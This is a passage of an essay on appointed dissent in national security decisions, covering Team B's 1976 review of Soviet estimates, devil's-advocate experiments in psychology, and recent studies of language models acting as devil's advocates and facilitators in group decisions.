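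A model would also have had trouble avoiding the belief itself. After 1973 Yoel Ben Porat, a former head of Unit 8200, searched for raw reports that had contradicted the conception. He told Bar that analysts had judged most of them unreliable and had never filed them. A model working from Aman's files in 2023 could have missed contrary reports for the same reason. Aman could have instructed it to assume that Hamas was not deterred, but only if someone there had thought to do so.

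An AI that checked every assessment and usually found nothing alarming might even have given Israel's leaders one more reason not to worry. Before both surprises, they felt safe doubting that war was coming because they relied on a technical system for warning if they were wrong. In 1973 that system was the listening devices in Egypt, and in 2023 it was mainly a secret set of Unit 8200 projects that gave deep access to Hamas's communications.

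## Does an opposing team judge better? Team B in 1976

The head of Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit worked almost alone, and Israel's leaders did nothing about his papers. Team B, a group of outside experts who reviewed American intelligence on the Soviet Union in 1976, got attention easily. It had access to secret files, well-known members and the backing of a presidential board, and within weeks its conclusions were in *The New York Times*. Its case can help show whether a competing team gets closer to the truth than the analysts it challenges, because some Soviet archives have since opened and historians can check a good part of what it claimed.

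### The quarrel over Soviet missiles

Every year the US intelligence agencies set out their joint view of Soviet nuclear forces in a National Intelligence Estimate. The CIA led the drafting. The State Department, the Defense Department and the armed services took part and could record dissents.

These estimates had been wrong in both directions, as former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In December 1957 the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. They then overcorrected. In 1964 they estimated that the Soviets would not try to match the United States in missiles and bombers, and they repeated this for four years while the Soviets set about doing so.

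By the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members included the physicist Edward Teller, thought the estimates were still too low. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's report *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed to President Ford in August 1975 that a second group analyze the same evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, with the unanimous support of the other agency chiefs, suggested that the board first examine the estimate then in preparation. The board found weaknesses in it and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had by then replaced Colby, agreed.

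### How the exercise worked

There were three B Teams. One examined the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and another examined Soviet defenses against low-flying bombers. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", examined Soviet strategic objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members included General Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its advisers included the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and a young official, Paul Wolfowitz.

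The panels saw the same secret data as the government's analysts, who became "Team A". The two sides wrote separately, with occasional contact, and held three formal meetings once the panels had first drafts. Their tasks differed, since the official analysts were already working on a broad estimate of Soviet nuclear forces, while Pipes's panel could choose its subjects and had at most twelve weeks.

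The results were supposed to stay secret. On December 2 Pipes told his colleagues that he would press the board to circulate the report as widely as possible, according to the minutes and accompanying papers in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort and discredit the report. The *Times* article appeared on December 26 and cited a view that the panel had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee found this claim untrue and never learned who had talked to the press.

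### A question that allowed one answer

Pipes's panel acknowledged in its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), that the board and the CIA had set it up to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates held. It added that the organizers had deliberately picked members known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

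This design could hardly have produced any other answer. People can make a good case for many conclusions from a large, ambiguous body of evidence, and those who already hold one will find the case for it. The panel would have reported that the official estimates were too mild if the Soviets had been planning to win a nuclear war, and very probably also if they had been frightened and overstretched. A reader who knew how the organizers had chosen the members could therefore learn little from the verdict, though the arguments might still be worth reading.

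The minutes show that Team B's members settled on their approach at their first meeting, on August 18. They agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the idea that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. They planned to outline their report on September 8 and to hear from outside experts a week later. Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended the panel, insisted that Pipes had not written about Soviet intentions before looking at the data. That may be so, and several members had spent years studying such data, but the schedule suggests that they did not expect the briefings to change the report much.

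Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan gave a better defense. He thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the official estimators, because the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He believed that committees drift towards consensus, and that a one-sided critique forces them to face weaknesses in arguments they have grown comfortable with.

Courts work on a similar principle, but a court has an opposing lawyer and a judge. The official analysts who faced Team B were not advocates for the other side. They held a wide range of views, and more of them came from the Defense Department than from the CIA or the State Department, as Senator Gary Hart pointed out. The agencies also sent fairly junior specialists to debate what the Senate committee called "prestigious and articulate" authorities. George's multiple advocacy would have required a better match.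 No one had the job of deciding which side had argued better.

The Senate committee wanted more outside review, but it complained that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome on Soviet objectives. It also found that the CIA had supervised Pipes's panel loosely. The board and the CIA's director had agreed that the panel would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but it spent much of its effort on old estimates, the committee found. The committee recommended that future panels represent a broad range of opinion. It declined to say who was right about the Soviet Union, which Wallop thought absurd because the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy.

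### What the panel claimed and what turned up later

The panel mainly accused American analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts supposed that the Soviets wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. The panel believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

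Some of its supporting claims were specific enough to check. The later figures in this table come from Garthoff:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfire bombers | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 |
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | The program would "continue apace" | None deployed |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | Might be converted to reach the United States | None converted |
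| Military spending | The civilian economy had not held back nuclear forces and probably would not | Total military spending grew about 2 percent a year from 1976; weapons purchases were almost flat |
| Civil defense | On course to keep casualties in a nuclear war "acceptable"; the Soviet goal was under 10 million | A CIA estimate of 40 million, including 15 million dead, with full sheltering and evacuation |

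The civil defense figures are two conflicting estimates that no war has tested. Team B warned that the Soviets could convert the SS-20, so the fact that they didn't counts only slightly against the warning. The forecasts about bombers and money were wrong by a wide margin.

The panel made its error about money despite having some good new evidence. An informant who had examined the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported that it was twice as large as US intelligence had thought. The agencies had already accepted this and were revising their figures. Pipes's panel took it as proof that the military had first claim on everything. But the higher figure meant that the forces the agencies had already counted cost about twice as much as they had believed. That was a much heavier burden on the economy, which should have made an economic limit more likely.

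Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. His conclusion is fair for the criticisms about weapons, but a little too sweeping for the charge of mirror-imaging.

### When there was nothing to see

The panel's reasoning was weakest where it had the least evidence. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the US nuclear force for the Soviets to destroy, because the Soviets couldn't find them. The Soviets were spending heavily on research into detecting submarines without sound, such as by magnetism or traces left in the water. According to the official estimate, they had "little potential" for success within ten years, and US intelligence had seen no working system.

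The panel found it "difficult to understand" that no system had appeared after so much spending. It suggested this might mean the Soviets had already deployed some systems and would deploy more.

Simple arithmetic shows the error in this reasoning. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that a secret system exists. US intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of finding no sign of the system if it existed, and would certainly find none if it didn't. After a fruitless search, the chance that it exists is (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1), or about 11 percent. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, the chance would stay at 20 percent, but finding nothing could never raise it.

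The threat never appeared, but the panel did have a more modest point. The agencies knew little about this research, so their confident ten-year forecast deserved a challenge. The panel sensibly asked for a thorough review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality", although its own members had been chosen because they were not neutral. It also complained that the estimate put the chance of Soviet success at zero, when the estimate had said "little potential".

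The panel treated contrary evidence in much the same way. Its report fairly lists the reasons for thinking the Soviets meant the Backfire for Europe and China: they had few tanker aircraft, rarely practiced refueling, flew short missions and did not use the Arctic bases that would have put America within the plane's range. It then adds that the bomber's real purpose might not become clear until there were more of them. On the largest question, the panel attributed Soviet caution to a realistic view that the balance of power was not yet favorable enough. Caution therefore didn't count against a theory that aggression would have confirmed. An analyst using Richards Heuer's method, which looks for evidence that separates one explanation from another, would have noticed this immediately.

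### Did the technical panels do better?

The Senate committee found the technical discussions the most rewarding part of the Team B exercise, with give-and-take between the two sides, whereas the argument over Soviet objectives was heated and settled little. The technical discussions may have gone better because people who disagree about something like a guidance system can still agree on what evidence would prove them wrong.

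Good manners did not guarantee a good answer, though. At a joint meeting in September 1976, Roland Herbst said for the accuracy panel that a missile's accuracy depends on the quality of its guidance system, and that no data were available on the guidance of the two most important new missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. The panel still believed that Soviet instruments were better than the official estimate allowed.

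Soviet records now offer a check. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle inside which half the warheads land, so a smaller figure is better. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared American estimates with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, held at Stanford:

| Soviet missiles | US estimate | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First type with several independently aimed warheads, deployed from the mid-1970s | 470 meters; about 400 after 1976 | 650–700 meters |
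| Improved versions, deployed from 1979 | 220–280 meters | 350–430 meters |

The official estimate already overstated the accuracy of the first missiles, and the panel argued that they were even more accurate. Accuracy mattered because a warhead has to land close to a concrete silo to destroy the missile inside. In 1981 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could destroy 75 to 80 percent of America's Minuteman missiles in their silos by aiming two warheads at each. Podvig calculates that the Soviets barely reached that level in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

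Podvig and Garthoff disagree about how much the panel was to blame for the revised estimates of missile accuracy. Podvig notes that the estimate for the first missiles went from 470 to 400 meters after the panel challenged it. Garthoff thinks the panel had no influence and that the agencies revised their estimates because Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected. But those tests involved the improved versions of the missiles, so the panel may have influenced the smaller revision but not the larger one, which alarmed Washington more.

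The air defense panel is harder to grade. One of its members told the joint meeting that the Soviets could probably cut an attacking bomber force to 10 or 15 percent of its original size, a claim that only a war could have tested.

### What the defenders got right

In February 1977, staff who reviewed the quality of intelligence across the agencies drafted *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977), an assessment of Pipes's report. They had good reason to be hostile, and they found that the panel had "asserted, not documented" its alternative view. They also rejected its suggestion that estimators had bent their findings to suit arms control. But after reading the estimates back to 1960, they upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. Analysts had assumed that the Soviets would settle for rough equality. Soviet military writings available at the time, which no one had studied properly,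 showed that Moscow had toyed with the American idea of deterrence under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s.

So the panel had found a real gap, because the agencies counted missiles well but paid too little attention to what Soviet officers wrote. The exercise also made the subject harder to neglect. A CIA memo on the staff's findings said that nobody could now claim there was little demand for deeper analysis of Soviet objectives, and it recommended bringing in outside scholars.

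The panel may not have filled the gap correctly. Soviet military doctrine did call for fighting and winning a nuclear war if one came. But in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), Pipes noted that an American defense secretary had said anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a war deserved impeachment. Pipes took this as a sign that Washington had given up its faith in mutual destruction. The remark also weakens his argument, because few people would conclude from it that the United States thought a nuclear war was worth having.

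Interviews with former Soviet defense officials support the same conclusion. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the officials describe leaders who understood that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still backed preparations to fight one. Podvig adds that Soviet leaders debated fiercely around 1970 whether to keep vulnerable missiles that were useful mainly for striking first, and chose instead to put new ones in hardened silos, where they could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. Retired officers have reasons to present their old plans as defensive, but the modest accuracy of the missiles supports their account.

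Admirers still make larger claims for the panel. *Intelligence Report of Team B*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, credits it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The paper reprints extracts from the panel's report but omits the sentence disclosing that the organizers chose the members for their somber views.

### The critics and the trillion dollars

The critics' main concern is the exercise's effect on policy. In *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993), Anne Cahn and John Prados examined whether the outside experts had contributed to the American military buildup of the 1980s. Cahn later wrote a book on the episode, subtitled *The Right Attacks the CIA*. Hart had made a similar accusation in 1978, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He thought it had intimidated analysts with more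 balanced views.

There is good evidence for the political motive. Several people around the board and the panel were campaigning against détente, and Pipes went on to work in Ronald Reagan's White House. By early 1978 Moynihan could say that the panel's view had gone "from heresy to respectability". The trillion dollars are harder to attribute to a panel that met for one autumn. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 did much to persuade Americans that Moscow was dangerous, and the official estimates of the period were also too high. Garthoff found that from 1978 to 1985 even the low end of their forecasts for Soviet warheads exceeded what the Soviets deployed.

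That last finding is the strongest criticism of the choice of panel. The board appointed people to argue that the estimates were too low just as they were becoming too high. Moynihan unintentionally gave a second example when he defended one-sided panels. He said that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used experts who had rightly doubted the "missile gap", the large overestimate of the late 1950s. But the estimates began to run too low in 1963, and those experts would have pushed them lower still. It is natural to choose an opposing team that would correct the last error, but in both cases this favored people who would push the estimates in the wrong direction.

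Garthoff suggests that the government needed a more imaginative "Team C". With hindsight, its most valuable member would have been someone willing to argue that the Soviet economy was failing and that a Soviet leader might want to end the arms race, but nobody on the board was looking for such a person. Within ten years, Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to end it.

### A standing unit without a fixed side

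The CIA's Red Cell avoids some of these problems. George Tenet, then the agency's director, set it up immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to think about threats that ordinary analysis might miss. This small group writes short, openly speculative papers on many subjects. In a 2010 paper that WikiLeaks published, it examined what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

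The Red Cell's members have no single thesis to defend, and a silly paper does little harm. They also work for the agency they challenge, so their independence depends on its director. Because their papers mostly explore possibilities, it is hard to say how often they have been right. We can count Team B's mistakes, so Team B is more useful evidence on whether opposing teams judge better.

### How a machine could repeat the mistake

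A language model would do Team B's job very well. If staff gave it the 1976 file on the Backfire bomber and asked whether there was a good case that the plane threatened America, it would build one from the refueling equipment and the expanding factory. It would do this whether or not the case was true, because that was the instruction. A president who read the memo without the instruction might mistake a one-sided argument for an assessment.

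In 1976, a second panel to argue that the official estimate exaggerated the threat would have needed another set of cleared experts and another twelve weeks. A model can write briefs for both sides in an afternoon, and staff can also ask it for an assessment without telling it which way to lean. If the two briefs are equally convincing, the president should know that the file doesn't settle the question. Requesting both briefs won't remove any bias the model has, such as one towards escalation, but it stops an official from choosing the direction of dissent and then presenting the result as independent.

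Briefs that are easy to produce can also make the problem worse. An office that wants a bigger defense budget could generate ten and circulate the most frightening. The Senate could examine how the board had picked its team because there were letters and minutes. For a later inquiry to examine how an office picked its AI brief, staff would need to keep every prompt and answer, including the ones nobody liked.

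Team B also had no agreed way to score forecasts, although it recommended one for others. It wanted each major estimate to include a review of the past two to ten years of forecasts, written by analysts who had not made them. This is a good idea, and it would work for an AI too. The Brier score, a standard method, squares the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose Pipes's panel had put a 60 percent chance on the Soviets having at least 400 Backfires by early 1984, and the official analysts had said 20 percent. There were 235, so the panel would have scored 0.36 and the analysts 0.04.

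Counting correct forecasts would not be enough. *On the Accuracy*, an essay by an official who worked on the estimates, compares such a count to the batting average of a major league team playing amateurs, because most of the judgments were too easy to prove much. Scoring both sides on the same questions largely avoids this problem, since an easy question is easy for both. An annual estimate of a rival's forces also contains dozens of forecasts about numbers and dates, so a track record would build up quickly.

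Claims about what a rival wants can't be scored directly, but staff can require the AI to say, before it sees new evidence, what it would expect to find if it were wrong. If asked this about the Backfire, the panel might have answered that a bomber meant for Europe and China would have few tankers and no Arctic training, and then noticed that the Backfire fit that description.

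## Do appointed dissenters improve group decisions? The experiments

Experiments can test appointed dissenters more fairly than historical cases like Team B in 1976 or the Devil's Advocate Unit in 2023, because psychologists can give dozens of groups the same problem and put a dissenter in only some of them. They have done this with people for decades and with language models since about 2024. The groups mostly made decisions like which pilot or professor to hire, so applying the results to war requires some care.

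### Arguing on purpose

Early results favored the devil's advocate. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways of running a strategy meeting. Consensus groups talked until they agreed. In devil's-advocacy groups, some members drew up a plan and others attacked it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also had to produce a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry led to better recommendations than consensus did, but the consensus groups were happier and more willing to accept their decisions. Alexander George admitted this conflict between quality and acceptance in his notes.

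Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offered an explanation by comparing each group's work with what its members could do alone. Groups that argued did better than their average member, but consensus groups did not, and might have done about as well by using one randomly chosen member's answer. The advantage of arguing may depend on the task, however, since researchers who replaced the written business case with a computerized business game got different results.

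Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on devil's advocacy in 1990, and later writers have described his findings in different ways. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) say he found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, cite his work as evidence that the technique improves group decisions. The difference matters for a cabinet because a president may read a critique alone or hear it in front of eight colleagues.

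Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also doubt that dissent itself causes the improvement. A rule that somebody must criticize the plan makes a group slow down and go through its assumptions, and that routine may be what helps. If so, the case for machine dissent is stronger, because software can enforce a routine whether or not anyone believes that it means what it writes.

### The same words from someone who means them

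Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted for years that a devil's advocate could substitute for a real dissenter. She describes how she tested this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed an injury case by computer. They had to agree on how much the victim should get for pain and suffering, and everyone initially favored less than $150,000.

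Each person received scripted messages that appeared to come from the others. In some groups, all the messages agreed. In other groups, one member argued for a high award, either as a personal opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were the same in both cases.

Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. People who had faced a real dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting the low figure they started with.

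Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then looked for a version of the technique that worked. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the dissent from a script. The study tested three kinds of devil's advocate. One kept her opinion to herself. Another was known to disagree with what she was arguing. The third was known to agree with it, so she differed from an authentic dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the role. Authentic dissent improved both the number and quality of the solutions that people came up with afterwards, but none of the three devil's advocates made a significant difference to either.

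Like that last devil's advocate, George Ball believed what he argued. If Nemeth's result applies to presidents, the label could have greatly reduced his effect, even on colleagues who knew he was sincere.

Nemeth's explanation, which she repeats in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can change the mind of a person who is playing a part. When an opponent in an ordinary argument refuses to give way, people wonder what that person knows, but a devil's advocate who does so is just doing the job. The others can practice their rebuttals without risking having to concede, and may end up feeling that their plan has passed a test.

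An experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey supports the idea that this feeling matters. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The experimenters measured how much each group favored information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than devil's advocacy did. An important reason was that it left groups less confident, so they had more reason to look for opposing information.

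These experiments measured participants' thoughts, ideas and search for information, not whether their decisions were correct. A devil's advocate who leaves a group more convinced does no harm if the group was right. But Nemeth's setup resembles AI dissent more than it first appears to, because her participants read objections on a screen, as a cabinet would read an AI's. Their reactions depended on why they thought someone had written the objections, and everyone would know that an AI devil's advocate objects because it was told to. Better-written objections would not remove that problem. It might help to ask the model for a plain assessment before assigning it a side, and to tell the president which objections were already in that assessment.

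### When one person has the missing fact

A dissenter's knowledge sometimes matters more than their conviction. In September 2023 the head of Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit could explain why Hamas might want to fight, but a few sergeants knew that Hamas was rehearsing for it. Psychologists study this kind of divided knowledge with the hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that individual members hold.

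Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others had four good points and six bad ones. But the experimenters divided the facts so that most of the best candidate's strengths, and all of the other candidates' weaknesses, were each known to only one member. The students studied their own facts, picked a favorite and handed back their sheets. The experimenters then formed the groups based on which candidate each student had picked.

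| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All three members favored the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and nobody favored the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one favored the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Groups that started out in agreement talked for about 15 minutes on average and mentioned 54 percent of the facts. One of them mentioned no facts, because its members only told each other whom they preferred. Groups with a disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71 percent, and a lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split.

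So a dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong, although three-quarters of those groups still failed. Having a member who already preferred the right answer helped far more. Part of that gap may come from differences between the people, since the experimenters couldn't randomly assign who would favor the best candidate. Even so, the result lends some support to George's approach of finding a real advocate for each option.

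None of these dissenters had been appointed. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested appointed dissenters with a hidden-profile murder mystery. According to Roberto (2012), they asked one member in some groups to question assumptions, probe the group's reasoning and encourage the others to think differently. Groups with this devil's advocate did much better than groups without one. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the facts are harder to piece together, and they recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive conflict.

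This is hard to reconcile with Nemeth's findings unless the two kinds of devil's advocate did different jobs. Nemeth's argued for a position, while the one in the murder mystery mostly asked questions. If someone asks why the group has ruled out a suspect, the answer can bring out a new fact even though everyone knows the questioner is playing a part. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiments differed in other ways too. If it is right, it would suggest using an AI to draw facts out of people rather than to argue with them.

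### A model that decides when to interrupt

Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues ran an early test of an AI devil's advocate in 2024. Groups received recommendations from an AI, and a separate language model argued against either those recommendations or the majority's opinion. Arguing against the recommendations showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on them.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested groups that had no other AI to advise them. They recruited 414 people online, put them in 138 groups of three and gave each group a hidden-profile task in which it had to choose the best of three candidates for a professor's job.

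Each candidate had ten ratings, and the best candidate was the one with the most ratings of "exceptional". Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each. Everyone could see four of each candidate's ratings, and each participant also had two that nobody else saw. Based only on their own sheets, one participant would favor A, another B and the third C. The participant who leaned towards C was the only one who knew that A was exceptional at collaborations. If that participant never mentioned it, the three candidates would look tied.

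A third of the groups had no help. In another third, a language model posted messages to the whole group. In the rest, it wrote to each member privately. It could do three things: summarize the discussion, nudge someone who had gone quiet, or play devil's advocate. It chose between them like this:

1. Every ten seconds, the software checked the chat for new messages.
2. When it found one, the model (GPT-5) scored each kind of message from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. Devil's advocacy scored high when the group was agreeing quickly and nobody had objected. It scored low if people were already disagreeing or the model had played devil's advocate recently.
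3. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of that kind in fewer than 75 words. As devil's advocate, it named the group's current favorite, picked a rival and gave strong reasons for choosing the rival.
4. Before the message went out, the software checked the chat again. If anyone had written something in the meantime, it threw the message away and started over.

People are less likely to ignore an objector that speaks only when they are agreeing too easily. A cabinet could copy this feature fairly easily, at least for written discussions.

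Of the 46 groups without help, 15 (32.6 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate. In each of the two AI conditions, 26 of 46 groups (56.5 percent) did. The odds of success were about 2.7 times as high with the AI, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 5.6. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it could be modest or very large.

The model did this without access to anyone's ratings or the right answer, which is encouraging for governments that might not want to show an AI their most secret files. But when it wrote to the whole group, its instructions listed all ten criteria and which participant held each one, so it could detect that nobody had mentioned collaborations yet and identify whom to ask. A national security adviser rarely has a list of the facts that are still missing.

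### What the improvement does not settle

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from dissent, because the model was also summarizing and nudging. Nearly every participant saw a summary, but only 56 percent of those who got private messages, and 76 percent of those in the shared version, saw the model play devil's advocate. Both versions did equally well, which might mean that the devil's advocate added little, or that private messages had some other advantage that offset the lower exposure to it. To find out, someone would have to rerun the experiment with each of the three functions switched on alone. The summaries could account for most of the improvement, since three people comparing thirty ratings in a chat window mainly need help keeping track of them.

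The groups also disagreed a lot before the AI joined. Each member's sheet pointed to a different candidate, one of whom was the right choice. In a cabinet, the dangerous case is when everybody leans the same wrong way, as in the groups that chose the best pilot only 7 percent of the time. Córdova and colleagues suggest testing that case in future.

The scoring also makes the improvement harder to interpret. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for A, so two votes out of three counted as a failure. Groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and they sent about 60 percent more messages expressing agreement. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from divided groups uniting behind a candidate whom most of them already preferred. That is useful on a hiring committee, but a devil's advocate is meant to encourage dissent, and uniting a cabinet behind a mistaken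 view about a war could do harm.

Other evidence is less favorable. Córdova and colleagues cite an experiment by Alsobay and others in which an AI facilitator got groups to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. The AI did about as well as participants who were assigned to facilitate. Neither experiment compared the AI with a trained facilitator, which is what a good custodian would be.

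Participants preferred the shared version. Some who got private messages disliked that the AI was telling each member something different. Cabinet secretaries whose departments each run their own model would be in much the same position.

### Three seniors, one junior and an AI

All of these groups were made up of equals. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, built a small hierarchy. They divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and drew the roles at random. The seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior earned a bonus. (In the end everyone got the same pay.)

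Each group chose an employee to promote in one session and a contractor to hire in another. Seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability, and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior nearly always started out in a minority of one. In only one of the sessions, a language model raised a gentle objection to the majority view after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also write to the model privately. Without the seniors knowing, it would rephrase the junior's view and post it as its own, mixed in with its own objections.

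| Juniors' average score out of 7 | No AI | AI objects | AI objects and relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

The seniors' scores hardly changed. When the AI only objected, juniors were more satisfied and felt less alone. "It wasn't just me that had a different opinion," one of them said. This fits an older finding, which Nemeth mentions in her interview with Behavioral Scientist, that a single challenge to a majority frees others to disagree even if the challenger is wrong. But the juniors in these groups did not feel safer and wrote no more than they had without the AI. The final decision followed the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time.

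Those 80 percent may have been good decisions, since neither task had a right answer. Still, it is worrying that the AI left juniors happier with a process that usually went against them, much as regular turns to speak did for George Ball.

The go-between directly tested one of the main hopes for machine dissent, that an official afraid to voice a doubt could let an AI do it. Juniors felt less safe, less influential and less supported by their teammates, because they had to watch seniors ignore their views when the AI presented them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," said one senior. Another said that the AI's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person. Juniors also complained that they had to wait for the AI's next turn to speak, and one thought the AI made their idea sound too formal.

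Only a dozen juniors used the go-between, and they risked no more than a small bonus, whereas the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council lost his post. Lee and colleagues accept that a protected channel might still be worthwhile where open dissent is severely punished, and an official in real danger might willingly put up with being ignored. The president would see the objection, but might give it less weight than if a person had signed it.

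Some seniors also noticed that the AI changed its position whenever the group did, which made it look contrary for the sake of it. The same could happen with the model that Córdova and colleagues used, which had to identify the group's current favorite and argue for a rival. Nemeth thinks a dissenter makes people doubt themselves by persisting, and a model that changes position whenever the majority does can't persist. A government could instead have the model write down its objections before the meeting and drop one only when somebody produces evidence against it.

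Lee and colleagues suggest making the AI harder to ignore, for instance by having each member reply briefly to an objection before the group finalizes its decision. Gerber wants a similar rule for military planners. Nobody has yet tested whether requiring such replies would change what the senior members decide.

### What dissent costs in effort

A devil's advocate takes up attention, which is scarce in a crisis. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured mental workload in 12 groups with the same mix of seniors and juniors. On a seven-point scale, workload averaged 3.93 without the AI and 4.12 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 48 people, the experiment could have missed a small increase.

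The interviews were less reassuring. One junior thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, it would be better to save the energy and decide without the AI. A senior found the objections useful at first but tended to ignore them as the 20-minute discussion went on.

The 2025 and 2026 papers probably describe some of the same sessions. In both papers, the juniors' safety score with the objecting AI is 4.08, and two of the juniors' remarks appear in nearly the same words. Their results should therefore not count as two separate confirmations that AI objections make juniors more satisfied.

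### From the chat room to the cabinet room

The prizes in these experiments were tiny. Córdova and colleagues paid each member of a successful group an extra $1.50, and the students who chose the right pilot entered a raffle for music vouchers. People with so little at stake may not bother to share what they know, and an AI that prompts them would then look more useful than it would be in a cabinet. They also have no plan of their own to defend. A defense secretary who has spent months on a plan has much more reason to rehearse the case for it when a devil's advocate attacks it, so the backfire effect that Nemeth found could be worse in government.

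Not all the participants were students or strangers recruited online. The 2002 experiment used employees and managers, and *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) recruited fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. But counting how often the word "exceptional" appears takes no expertise. An AI that objects to an air campaign has to defend its objection to people who have planned such campaigns, and a single elementary mistake could discredit its other objections.

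The hierarchy in the Korean groups lasted for an afternoon at most, and three equal seniors shared the power. None of the experiments had a single member who could overrule everyone else, as a president can in a cabinet. The improvement in unanimous voting is therefore less relevant to cabinets, because a president can go to war when the cabinet is divided or stay out of a war that the whole cabinet supports. An AI also need not persuade the rest of the cabinet if the president is listening.

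The experiments were also all short. Half of the groups choosing a professor finished in under eight minutes. A cabinet would hear from the same devil's advocate at many meetings, possibly for years. If a senior can start ignoring an AI within 20 minutes, some of its effect may come from novelty. Córdova and colleagues also worry that, over time, groups that get used to such help could lose the ability to organize their own discussions.

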